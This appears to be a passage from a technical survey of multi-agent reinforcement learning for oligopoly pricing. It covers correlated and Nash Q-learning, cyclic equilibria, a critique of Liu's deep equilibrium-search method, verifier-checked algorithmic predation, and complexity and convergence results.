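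Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because their conditions are linear, but there are usually even more of them. Correlated Q-learning therefore comes in several versions, each with its own selection rule. The utilitarian version maximises the sum of payoffs and the egalitarian version maximises the payoff of the worst-off player. In the standards game, the egalitarian rule selects the coin toss, while the utilitarian rule ranks the coin toss and either standard equally. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved that certain versions converge in games where the players' interests are exactly opposed or identical, but oligopoly is neither kind of game.

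Shoham and colleagues object that the referee's signal may not be available when the agents play. In a market, having a referee tell competing firms what to charge would look very much like a cartel.

More recent methods steer learning towards Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. Wang and Wu cite Pareto Actor-Critic, which does this for no-conflict games, in which all the players prefer the same outcome. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) covers games where interests conflict, using swap regret, the amount an agent would have gained if it had played a different action every time it chose a particular one. If every agent's average swap regret is close to zero, their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium. During training, a neural network uses all the agents' observations and actions to estimate each agent's regret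 for every alternative action. The agents then maximise the sum of their values, subject to a limit on each agent's regret. If an agent's regret exceeds the limit, its penalty weight rises until the regret falls.

In Stag Hunt, where both players earn 4 if they cooperate but either can secure 3 alone, the method reached cooperation, while the standard algorithms tended towards the safe choice. In Harvest, a simulated commons where apples grow back faster if the players leave more on the trees, its collective reward was 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO, a standard algorithm that also trains the agents centrally, but MAPPO divided the reward more equally.

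The result for the prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. Phi-Actor-Critic reached mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Cooperation is therefore not a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the regret of 2 is far above the method's limit of 0.15. Mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the policies punished defection, but the learning curves do not show whether they did. In the larger experiments, the low regret that Lee and colleagues report is the network's estimate, not a value computed from a best response.

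These methods define "social welfare" as the sum of the agents' rewards, which is a problem for pricing. If the agents are firms, that sum is their joint profit and leaves out consumers, so maximising it leads to the monopoly price.

### Games that Q-values cannot solve

Even agents that agree on a selection rule can fail, because the Q-values may not contain enough information to recover the equilibrium. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed this with a two-player, two-state game. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and the player who moves can either keep the game in its current state or send it to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4.

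The following table gives the rewards in their game, and in a second game constructed from it by raising four of the rewards by 0.25:

| Move | Rewards to players 1, 2 | Rewards in the second game | Q-values in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

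Neither game has an equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and player 1 then prefers to send again. Each game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which both players randomize. In the first game, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In the second, both send with probability 1/2.

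The Q-values at these two equilibria are identical. Each player's two Q-values are equal, so it is indifferent between its moves, and its Q-values don't determine how often it should make each one. Those probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent, and they depend on the rewards. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but different probabilities.

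The theorem rules out any general method that learns only Q-values and derives a stationary equilibrium from them, including Nash Q-learning and correlated Q-learning with any selection rule. In the first game, updates that start from zero never converge to the equilibrium values. The theorem does not rule out methods that also store state values or policies. The trigger strategies above are a milder case of the same problem, since the Q-values are the same in every state but the firms' prices are not.

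Zinkevich and colleagues suggest a different target, the cyclic equilibrium. This is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in order and then repeat, such that no player can gain by deviating at any point. The time step determines which policy applies, so the players do not react to deviations as they would under a trigger strategy. A cyclic equilibrium also differs from an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices change but each firm's reaction rule stays the same.

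In the first game, the updates settle into a cycle of five policies. When the players follow this cycle, player 1 sends, then player 2 keeps for three periods and sends back. Player 1 earns 1.8 per period on average and player 2 earns 1.2, compared with about 1.2 and 1.1 in the stationary equilibrium. In two of the five policies both players keep. If learning stopped at either of those two policies, player 1 could raise its value from 4 to 9 by sending, even though the full cycle is an equilibrium.

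Such cycles are common in random games. Zinkevich and colleagues tested several selection rules on random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player. In 26% of these games, none of the rules reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

### A comparison on two small duopolies

Rawat compared Nash Q-learning with two simpler algorithms on the Cournot game with whole-unit quantities and a price-setting game. In the price game, each firm $i$ chooses a whole-number price $p_i$ from 0 to 9, sells $10-2p_i+p_j$ units, where $p_j$ is its rival's price, and pays 1 per unit. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both firms charge 4 and each earns 18.

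The two simpler algorithms were independent Q-learning and WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast, policy hill-climbing"). Both need only the firm's own reward. WoLF-PHC gradually shifts its policy towards the action that looks best, and does so faster when the policy is earning less than the average of its past policies would. Bowling and Veloso proved in 2002 that an idealised version converges to equilibrium in all games with two players and two actions each.

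Each algorithm played against a copy of itself for 50,000 periods in each of 20 runs. The table shows averages over the last 5,000 periods, with Rawat's error margins:

| Algorithm | Cournot quantity | Cournot profit | Price | Profit in price game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 2.95 ± 0.05 | 9.1 ± 0.0 | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 18.0 ± 0.0 |
| Nash Q-learning | 2.89 ± 0.33 | 8.8 ± 1.3 | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 18.0 ± 0.0 |
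| WoLF-PHC | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 9.0 ± 0.0 | 3.95 ± 0.05 | 17.8 ± 0.2 |

Nash Q-learning did no better than algorithms that have no information about the rival's payoffs, and its results varied most between runs in the game with several equilibria. The implementation also had the help of a rule that is not part of Hu and Wellman's method. When a stage game had several pure equilibria, it chose the one with the highest joint payoff. Rawat reports that this rule selects (3,3) in the Cournot game, but all three equilibria have a joint profit of 18, so something else must have broken the tie, such as the order in which the program lists them.

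The firms in these games have no memory, so no policy available to them can sustain high prices as an equilibrium. They also have little to gain from cooperating, since the highest average profit per firm on the grid, 10 in the Cournot game and 20 in the price game, is only 11% above the symmetric equilibrium profit. Both games have equilibria in pure strategies, so the comparison does not test whether the algorithms can learn to randomise. The same built-in rule selected the equilibrium for both Nash Q-learners, so they never had to agree on one.

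## Deep learning methods that search for a pricing equilibrium

The tables that Nash Q-learning needs grow quickly with the number of firms. If the state takes ten values and each firm can charge ten prices, each firm's table has 10,000 entries in a market of three firms and a million in a market of five. The usual remedy is to replace the tables with neural networks, which can estimate the value of a new combination of state and prices based on similar combinations that have already occurred.

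The step is easiest for two players with exactly opposed interests, because every equilibrium is then worth the same to a player and it hardly matters which one the solver returns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Nash-DQN, which Ding and colleagues built in 2022 for two-player Atari games. It combines the Nash update with DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning. A variant also trains an opponent to exploit the current policy.

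Pricing games lack this property. *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing* (Liu, preprint 2022, conference paper 2024) attempts the same step for any number of competing firms.

### Liu's market

Consumers in this market compare prices with a reference price, which is what they have come to expect. Write $\tilde x$ for the average of the firms' current prices and $\bar p$ for the reference price. Expected total demand is

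$$f=\beta_0+\beta_1\tilde x+\beta_2(\tilde x-\bar p),\qquad \beta_1<0,\ \beta_2\le 0 .$$

Demand falls as prices rise, and falls further if they exceed what consumers expected. The firms divide it by a softmax rule,

$$\Phi_n=\frac{e^{\phi(x_n)}}{\sum_i e^{\phi(x_i)}},\qquad \phi(x)=1-ax\ \text{ for } x<1/a,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ above},$$

where $x_n$ is firm $n$'s price. Production costs nothing, so firm $n$ earns $\Phi_n x_n f$ on average. Liu sets $a=0.1$, which makes customers slow to switch: if three firms charge the same price and one of them raises it by 1, that firm loses only about 7% of its share.

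The reference price is the state. Next period's reference price is the average of this period's prices plus random noise. Past prices shift demand directly here, whereas in the logit duopoly they matter to a firm only if its rival reacts to them. The firms observe the state and one another's prices but know neither the demand function nor how the reference price changes.

### Three networks and a search

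The method trains three networks. A value network takes the reference price and a joint action and estimates the action's value to each firm. A policy network takes the reference price and returns a joint policy, which gives each firm's probabilities over its ten prices. A gain network takes a joint policy and predicts, for each state, how much a firm could increase its value by changing only its own probabilities.

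Liu searches for the joint policy with the smallest predicted gain, which is zero at an equilibrium, instead of solving each stage game. The search uses TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that needs no gradients. It explores several small regions at once and runs more trials in the promising ones. The numbers it proposes for a firm may not form a probability distribution, so Liu's version rescales each firm's ten numbers to sum to 1. The search chooses 30 numbers per state with three firms and 50 with five.

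Each period of training goes as follows:

1. The policy network returns probabilities for the current reference price, and each firm draws its price from them.
2. The search estimates the most a firm could gain by deviating from this policy.
3. A further search looks for the joint policy with the smallest gain, according to the gain network.
4. The market returns profits and a new reference price, and the program stores the whole experience.
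5. A random batch of stored experiences updates the networks. The value network moves towards the Nash Q-learning target, the policy network towards the policy found in step 3, and the gain network towards the estimate from step 2.

If several policies have a gain close to zero, this loop has no rule for choosing among them, so the result depends on where the search starts and on the errors in the gain network. The firms can't aim for different equilibria, though, because one program chooses the policy for all of them.

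### A maximum in place of an expectation

A joint policy's value in a state is normally an expectation, the value of each joint action weighted by its probability. Liu's formula takes the single largest weighted term:

$$V_{\text{standard}}=\sum_{x}Q(s,x)\prod_n\pi_n(s,x_n),\qquad V_{\text{Liu}}=\max_{x}\,Q(s,x)\prod_n\pi_n(s,x_n).$$

Liu's formula gives a firm's true expected value if every firm chooses one price for certain. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose two firms have two prices each and every joint action is worth 10 to each firm. The formula gives 10 if both firms choose one price for certain, 5 if one randomises evenly, and 2.5 if both do. A firm that stops randomising against a randomising rival therefore seems to gain 2.5, although its true gain is zero. The search will tend to reject equilibria in which firms randomise, even if the game has no others.

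The same product also multiplies the next state's value in the learning target. If each of three firms puts probability 0.9 on its most likely price, the factor is $0.9^3\approx0.73$. With five firms it is 0.59. At the start of training, when the probabilities are nearly even, it is about 0.001 for three firms. The learners therefore discount future profits more heavily than their discount factor implies, and early on they maximise little more than the current period's profit.

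### Rewards inside the band

Liu ran the method on two markets:

| | Firms | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3 | 15 | −1.05 | −3.1 |
| Scenario 2 | 5 | 25 | −0.6 | −6.1 |

The losses of the value and policy networks fell during training, so each network came to fit its own targets, which may or may not have been right. For the main result, on profit, Liu computes a band of rewards that should correspond to Nash equilibrium, and the firms' average reward mostly ends up inside it.

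The claim to have found an equilibrium depends on the band. Liu includes in it every price at which a firm could gain less than 0.0001 by changing its price in a single period.

### Scenario 1 by hand

Take three firms that all charge $x$, and suppose the reference price is also $x$. The $\beta_2$ term vanishes and total demand is $15-1.05x$. If one firm raises its price slightly, it earns more per sale, loses some market share, and pushes up the average price by a third of the increase, which reduces total demand. At a one-period equilibrium these effects balance:

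$$\frac1x=a\left(1-\frac13\right)+\frac{4.15}{3\,(15-1.05x)} .$$

Here 4.15 is $-(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, the fall in total demand when the average price rises by 1. The solution is $x\approx4.85$, where the two terms on the right are 0.067 and 0.140. Each firm earns about 16.0 per period.

The derivation in Liu's appendix instead assumes that a firm's own price cut moves total demand one for one, as if every firm had cut its price. This removes the factor of 3 from the last denominator and lowers the equilibrium price to about 2.5. The appendix then replaces the change in market share with an exponential bound and, in differentiating it, omits the factor $a$ that makes customers slow to switch. With that error, a firm has no reason to deviate when $1/x=1+4.15/(15-1.05x)$, which gives a price of about 0.77. The band's formula comes from this derivation, so the band may describe a different market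 from the one the paper sets out.

Liu says that the game can have multiple Nash equilibria. For any given reference price, though, the stated profit function allows only one symmetric equilibrium of the one-period game. In the general version of the condition, total demand is $15+3.1\bar p-4.15x$. As $x$ rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they cross once. The logarithm of a firm's profit is concave in its own price below 10, so the crossing is a true best response and not merely a flat point. The equilibrium price moves with the reference price:

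| Reference price | One-period equilibrium price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 4.48 |
| 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 6 | 5.34 |
| 8 | 6.13 |

The appendix obtains several equilibria by varying two quantities that depend on the reference price and the market price. These are mostly equilibria of different one-period games, one for each reference price, just as changing the costs in the logit duopoly would give a different equilibrium. The repeated pricing game has a different kind of multiplicity, because the same firms in the same state can sustain either a low price or a high one.

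The reference price stays the same from one period to the next in only one row of the table. If it starts at 8, the firms charge 6.13, consumers come to expect 6.13, the firms then charge about 5.4, and the price settles at 4.85. In *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand*, Guo, Ying and colleagues (2023) call a point where the one-period equilibrium price equals the reference price a stationary Nash equilibrium. For a duopoly where each product has its own reference price and consumers can choose not to buy, they prove that this equilibrium is unique and that the two firms converge to it if each keeps adjusting its price in the direction that raises its current revenue, in ever smaller steps, without seeing the other's price.

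### Why the band is so wide

A tolerance of 0.0001 is strict. In the example, it would keep a common price within about 0.03 of 4.85, even with the gain measured per sale. Yet Liu reports a range of prices for each reference price, probably because the test covers only undercutting. Liu's caption describes the region of near-zero gain as the one where undercutting the market makes no significant difference.

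A firm can also gain by raising its price. Suppose the reference price is 4.85 and all three firms charge 3. None of them would gain by charging less, so these prices pass a test that checks only for undercutting. But a firm that raised its price to about 5.75 would increase its profit by 24%, from 17.6 to 21.8.

Profit is also a poor guide to price. If the price stays at $x$, each firm earns $x(15-1.05x)/3$, which rises and then falls as $x$ increases. Each firm earns 16.0 whether they all charge 4.85 or 9.44 forever, and a reward inside the band is compatible with both prices. The paper also prints the band's reward as $f(x)\,x$, without the market share. With three firms, this is three times what one firm earns, so if the code follows the printed formula, the band and the rewards plotted on it are on different scales.

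Supracompetitive prices, the usual sign of collusion, would not indicate collusion in scenario 1. With the reference price at 4.85, the common price that maximises the firms' joint profit in that period is about 3.62, which is below the one-period equilibrium price. A firm that raises its price drives customers out of the market, and its rivals bear two thirds of that loss while picking up few of its customers. Firms that cooperated for one period would therefore charge less, and each would earn 13% more.

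### A one-period equilibrium in a game that lasts

The most serious gap is that the band ignores the effect of today's price on tomorrow's demand, which is the reason for including a reference price. If all three firms charge 4.85 forever and the discount factor is 0.9, each firm's total discounted profit is about 160. Suppose one firm raises its price to 7.9 permanently while the others stay at 4.85. Its profit falls from 16.0 to 12.1 in the first period, because its price is far above what consumers expect. Consumers then expect a higher price, and the firm earns 18.8 in every later period. Its total discounted profit rises to about 181, so its best-response gain is at least 13%, although it could not have gained within a single period by moving away from 4.85.

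The result also holds when rivals react. At the one-period equilibrium, a slight price increase barely reduces current profit and raises next period's demand, even if rivals follow the schedule in the table above. If each firm takes its rivals' prices as fixed but accounts for its own price's effect on next period's demand, the condition for a steady price gives about 7.6. *Dynamic oligopoly pricing with reference-price effects* (Colombo and Labrecciosa, 2021) derives a Markov perfect equilibrium for forward-looking firms in a continuous-time game of this kind, whether or not consumers dislike losses more than they enjoy gains.

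Liu offers a proof that an approximate equilibrium of the one-period game guarantees an approximate equilibrium of the Markov game, but the proof allows the tolerance in the Markov game to be as large as necessary. Since profits are bounded, every profile of policies is an approximate equilibrium for a large enough tolerance. In the example, the tolerance would have to be at least 21 on a value of 160.

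The learned policies may be close to an equilibrium, but the published evidence is not enough to tell. Dynamic programming over the ten states and ten prices could test this almost instantly by finding a firm's best deviation while the other firms' policies are held fixed. It's a little surprising that the published results don't include the deviation gain for the final policies, since the method is built around that gain.

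### Training first, checking afterwards

Papers on equilibrium search more often report the gain directly. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each player's strategy with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, and scores the result by adding up how much each of the two players could gain by switching to a best response. This sum was 35.6% lower than the strongest alternative's in a forest protection game and 24.7% lower in a game where players divide a budget between contests.

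In one study, computing best responses after every update took too much computation, so the researchers tracked training progress by measuring the distance to equilibrium in a Cournot game whose single equilibrium they could derive. Shifting each firm's strategy towards whatever does well against the rival's current strategy approached the equilibrium much faster than responding to the average of the rival's past play. Such methods are guaranteed to converge only when players have opposed interests, and a game with one equilibrium can't show which equilibrium a method would reach when there are several.

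If training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, one can train by any convenient method and concentrate on checking the result. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) developed this approach for games with a few stages and continuous choices in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*. All players learn at once, each running a standard single-agent algorithm against the others, a setup called self-play. For each type of game, the researchers first compare the trained strategies with the exact solution in a version simple enough to solve by hand. They then drop the simplifying assumptions and rely on a separate program, the verifier, to check the strategies.

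The verifier fixes the rivals' strategies and searches for one player's best reply. It divides the player's possible observations and actions into grids, simulates many games, and picks the reply with the highest average payoff. Pieroth and colleagues prove that, with a fine enough grid and enough simulations, the estimated gain from this reply is at least as large as the gain from any smooth deterministic deviation. This is useful because the common alternative, training a new agent to exploit the frozen strategies, gives only a lower bound on the possible gain, since the agent may fail to learn a profitable deviation even if one exists.

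The proof requires rivals' reactions to be continuous, because otherwise the verifier can miss the best reply. For example, suppose a follower rewards the leader for choosing exactly $\sqrt2$ and punishes every other choice. No grid of fractions contains $\sqrt2$, so the verifier misses it however fine the grid is. Trigger strategies in pricing are also discontinuous, since the smallest departure from the agreed price makes the rival's price jump. This is not a problem if firms choose from a short list of prices, because the verifier can then check them all.

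The verifier also tests only for Nash equilibrium, not for stronger requirements such as subgame perfection, because game theorists still disagree about how to define them for continuous games.

### Predatory pricing in Selten's oligopoly

*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) applies the method to a pricing model that Reinhard Selten published in 1965. Firm $i$ has a demand level $D_i$ and a unit cost $c_i$. At price $p_i$ it sells $D_i-p_i$ units and earns $(p_i-c_i)(D_i-p_i)$. Its demand level next period is $D_i$ plus the average price minus $p_i$, so a firm that charges less than average gains customers gradually. Game theorists call this demand inertia.

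The game lasts a fixed number of periods, and this shapes the prices. With three firms that can't see demand and can't leave the market, a firm's equilibrium price is

$$p_t=\frac{D_t+c}{2}-\frac13\sum_{\tau>t}(p_\tau-c).$$

The price $(D_t+c)/2$ maximises the current period's profit. The firm charges less than this by a third of the sum of its future margins, because customers it wins now will pay those margins later. If all three firms have cost 0.8 and initial demand 1, the prices over four periods are 0.830, 0.844, 0.867 and 0.900. Firms compete hardest for customers at the start, and in the last period they charge the price that maximises current profit because there are no future margins left to earn.

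To study predation, the researchers added a rule that a firm whose demand falls below its unit cost leaves for good and the survivors take over its customers. No one had found an equilibrium of this version analytically. The researchers fixed the cost of two firms at 0.8, varied the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95 in 60 steps, and trained all three by self-play over four periods. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and Reinforce, and let firms see either every firm's demand or only the number of the current period. Five random seeds for each combination gave 1,200 runs of six to ten minutes each.

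The outcomes fall into four regimes as the third firm's cost rises. At the lowest costs, it drives out both rivals. At somewhat higher costs, it drives out one rival and shares the market with the other. At still higher costs, all three firms survive, and at the highest costs, the two rivals drive the third firm out. At a cost of 0.51, for example, the low-cost third firm first charges little more than its cost, one rival is gone by the third period, and the two survivors raise their prices.

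To check whether these outcomes were equilibria, the verifier divided each firm's observations and prices into 32 steps. Its search tree grows exponentially with the number of periods, so the game has only four. The largest gain it found in any run was 0.032, and the researchers conclude that all the outcomes are approximate equilibria.

For the firm whose cost varies, this is convincing at low costs, where the gain never exceeded 5% of what the firm could have earned. The evidence is weaker for the firms under attack. Their gain never exceeded 0.010, but it reached 49.6% of their best attainable profit. *Algorithmic Predation* treats such ratios as an artefact of dividing by a very small number, which is partly right. But 0.010 is exactly what a firm with cost 0.8 and demand 1 earns in a period at its most profitable price. A victim that overlooks half of its attainable profit might be leaving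 the market too readily, and how readily victims leave determines whether predation is profitable.

Exit also creates a difficulty for the proof, which assumes that profits don't jump. When a firm leaves, its customers immediately go to the surviving firms, whose profits therefore jump at the exit threshold. Pieroth and colleagues found that the verifier still worked in auctions, where payoffs also jump, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will work in this game.

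The result for firms that see only the period number deserves more weight than the study gives it. Such a firm's strategy is a list of four prices, so it can't threaten to punish a rival for staying. The same regimes still appeared, so predation here does not depend on threats that a firm might refuse to carry out. This removes much of the worry about testing only for Nash equilibrium.

The measure of predation is the extra profit a firm earns after a rival leaves minus the profit it gives up beforehand, both relative to the equilibrium without exit. This balance is positive for the low-cost firm whenever it drives a rival out. However, the formula ignores any surpluses before the exit and any shortfalls after it, so a positive balance doesn't quite prove that predation raised total profit.

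The study found that predation sometimes raised total welfare, because prices were very low during the predation and the firm that left was often inefficient. Two features of the set-up favour this conclusion. The game lasts only four periods, so the surviving firms have little time to charge high prices. The study also computes consumer surplus as $(D-p)^2$, twice the usual triangle under a linear demand curve, so consumer surplus counts double in total welfare.

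A finite game also avoids most of the equilibrium selection problem. Without exit, Selten's game with observable demand has only one equilibrium in which each firm's price depends linearly on its demand. The fixed last period also removes the usual support for trigger strategies. Allowing exit brings back some multiplicity, because when the low-cost firm drives out one of two rivals with identical costs, swapping the rivals' policies gives another equilibrium in which the other rival leaves. The verifier would accept both equilibria, and which rival survives depends only on the training run.

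## What independent learners can and cannot be shown to reach

Liu's program chose the policies of all the firms at once. Rival firms are more likely to run separate learning programs, each with data on its own profit and perhaps its rivals' prices. These independent learners might fail to reach an equilibrium because finding one takes too long, or because their policies never settle.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

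PPAD is a class of search problems that all reduce to the same one. In an enormous network where each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, we are given a node where a path begins and must find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node must exist because every path has two ends, but no known algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the length of the network's description. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

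Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Earlier work had shown that finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-hard, and this hardness carries over because a one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state and a discount factor of zero. Their new result is that adding states and future payoffs does not put the problem in a harder class. They define a function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would raise that player's value. The policies this function leaves unchanged are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria, and finding a policy it barely changes reduces to the path puzzle.

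Unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm, no method finds an approximate equilibrium quickly in every finite Markov game. The same limit applies to learning, because simulating the learners would itself be a way to compute an equilibrium. But this result doesn't imply that any particular game is hard. In the logit duopoly with 15 prices, for example, a short calculation confirms that it is an equilibrium for both firms to charge 1.466 regardless of what happened earlier.

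The theorem is also about finding any equilibrium, and finding a specified one can be harder. In the path puzzle, finding the far end of the path that starts at the given node, rather than any end, is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains much harder problems than PPAD.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. It relaxes the correlated equilibrium used in correlated Q-learning by requiring only that no player gains by committing to one fixed action before the referee tells it which action to play. In one-shot games, linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly, and players approach the set of these equilibria without a referee if their average regret vanishes, where regret is what a player would have gained by always playing the best fixed action. The simplest version for a Markov game has one joint lottery over actions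 for each state, which the players use whenever the game is in that state.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard, even approximately. The result holds with only two players and with a discount factor and tolerance that stay fixed as the game grows. In the games used for the proof, players take turns, so only one player's action matters in each state. There are then no simultaneous choices to coordinate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Tirole's alternating-move duopoly has this form, although with seven prices it is small enough to solve.

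*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves the same hardness for games without turn-taking, in which both players affect the rewards, only one controls the next state, and each has two actions. In both papers, the unconditional hardness result at a fixed tolerance is for equilibria that must hold from every state. If the equilibrium condition has to hold only on average over the starting state, hardness at a fixed tolerance depends on an unproved hypothesis, PCP for PPAD.

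The results do not rule out lotteries that depend on the date as well as the state. Backward induction computes these easily if the game is known, and Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns them in an unknown game, using a number of samples that grows linearly with the number of players. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01, the plan covers about $\ln(100)/0.05\approx92$ periods, after which later profits hardly count. The firms would need a common clock and a shared source of random numbers, and they would learn a timetable of joint price lotteries.

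### Dynamics that cannot settle

A learning process might never settle, even with unlimited time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) considers dynamics, which are continuous rules that map the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones. It proves that in some games the long-run behaviour of every such rule differs from the set of Nash equilibria, and even from the set of approximate equilibria.

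Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem applies to a demanding definition of convergence. It therefore does not prove that learning cannot work. Under this definition, play must approach an equilibrium from every starting point, and every equilibrium must be a rest point. There must also be a single quantity that falls whenever play is out of equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria.

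The proof uses one particular degenerate game with three actions per player. In a degenerate game, some mixture of $k$ actions leaves the opponent with more than $k$ best replies. Almost all games are non-degenerate, but price and quantity grids can easily produce degenerate ones. The Cournot game on whole units is degenerate because a firm that produces 2 for certain leaves its rival with two best replies, 3 and 4.

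Without the last requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A rule that picks one Nash equilibrium and moves straight towards it from every starting point converges in every game. Biggar and colleagues also describe a rule for non-degenerate games, which always have an odd number of equilibria. It divides the space of strategies into regions with one equilibrium each.

Neither rule is a plausible model of learning, because the players cannot work out their next step. Under the first rule, computing a single step would give a line that contains the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time, so computing one step is as hard as solving the game. They conjecture that if some rule converges in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. The conjecture is much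 stronger than the hardness results above because it covers even rules that need exponentially many steps. It remains open, and Biggar and colleagues give reasons to think that the usual kind of proof can't settle it.

A Q-learner's next move depends on its table of estimates and on random experiments as well as on its current policy, so it is not a dynamic in this sense and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Garrido-Merchán points to a separate group of impossibility results for uncoupled learners, which include independent learners by design because their adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs.

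### Convergence near an equilibrium

A more modest aim is to show that learners who start close to an equilibrium will reach it. The clearest results are for gradient play. Each firm's policy is a table of probabilities, one for each state and price. Each firm repeatedly adjusts its table in the direction that raises its own value fastest, given the others' current tables, then projects the result back onto valid probabilities.

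*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that this process comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, provided that play can visit every state under every policy. This holds because a firm facing fixed rivals is solving a Markov decision problem. Although the firm's value is a complicated function of its policy, a policy that no small change can improve is already optimal. Gradient play may still circle without ever coming to rest.

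The same paper gives a region from which gradient play is certain to reach a strict equilibrium, one where every deviation makes the deviator worse off. Measure the distance between two policy profiles by adding up the differences in a firm's price probabilities in one state, and take the largest such sum over all firms and states. With rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ players, $|S|$ states and $|A_i|$ actions for player $i$, gradient play converges in a finite number of steps from any start within

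$$\frac{(1-\delta)^3}{8\,n\,|S|\sum_i|A_i|}\;\Delta .$$

The factor $\Delta$ is the equilibrium's value gap, the smallest weighted loss over all players and states. The weighted loss for a player in a state is the loss from playing the best non-equilibrium action once and then returning to the equilibrium policy, times the expected discounted number of visits to that state.

The duopoly of Calvano and colleagues has 2 players, 225 states and 30 actions in total, and its discount factor is 0.95:

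$$\frac{0.05^3}{8\times2\times225\times30}=\frac{0.000125}{108{,}000}\approx1.2\times10^{-9}.$$

The guaranteed radius is about one billionth of the value gap, and the value gap is small too. If the first period's state is equally likely to be any of the 225, a state that play never returns to receives only 1/225 of a visit. The radius for three equilibria is then:

| Equilibrium | Smallest loss from a wrong price | Value gap | Guaranteed radius |
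|---|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 1.505 | 0.00007 | $3.0\times10^{-7}$ | $3.5\times10^{-16}$ |
| Both always charge 1.466 | 0.0011 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $5.7\times10^{-15}$ |
| Both charge 1.931, and 1.466 for ever after any deviation | 0.0011 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $5.7\times10^{-15}$ |

These distances are close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, which is about $10^{-16}$ for numbers near 1, so in practice the theorem guarantees convergence to an equilibrium only for firms that are already playing it. The last two rows are equal because the smallest loss occurs in the states where both profiles prescribe 1.466. The formula therefore cannot show whether competitive or near-monopoly pricing attracts more starting points.

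The formula is only a lower bound, and real basins of attraction can be much larger. *Gradient play in stochastic games* includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.95 and two states, which signal with some error whether both players cooperated last period. Mutual cooperation costs each player 1 and mutual defection costs each 2, while a lone defector pays nothing and its victim pays 3. One strict equilibrium is to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. The players started by cooperating after a good signal with a random probability between 0.6 and 1. Each row summarises 1,000 runs:

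| Error rate of the signal | Loss from defecting once after a good signal | Runs that reached the cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 47.8% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 66.3% |
| 1% | 12.5 | 77.4% |

The formula guarantees convergence only within a radius of at most 0.000007 in this game, yet most runs at the lower error rates converged from starting distances of up to 0.8. The basin also grows with the loss from defecting, which is consistent with the theorem. But the percentages overstate the basin's share of all policies, because every run began with players who already defected after a bad signal. Players who first had to learn this punishment might have converged less often.

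The theorem can apply to several equilibria in the same game. Each strict equilibrium has its own region, and the regions can't overlap. In a second example from the paper, two players choose between two networks. Each earns 2 if they meet in the first, 1 if they meet in the second, and nothing if they are apart. The game has 13 strict equilibria, and gradient play from different random starts ended at different ones with different total rewards.

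That game belongs to a class called Markov potential games, in which a single function gives every player's gain from changing its own policy. Gradient play climbs this function, so it approaches the set of Nash equilibria from every start. The logit duopoly is not in this class. In a potential game, a rise in player 1's action must change player 2's marginal payoff by the same amount as a rise in player 2's action changes player 1's. If firm 1 charges 1.5 and firm 2 charges 1.9, a rise in firm 2's price increases firm 1's marginal profit from raising its own price, but a rise in firm 1's price reduces firm 2's.

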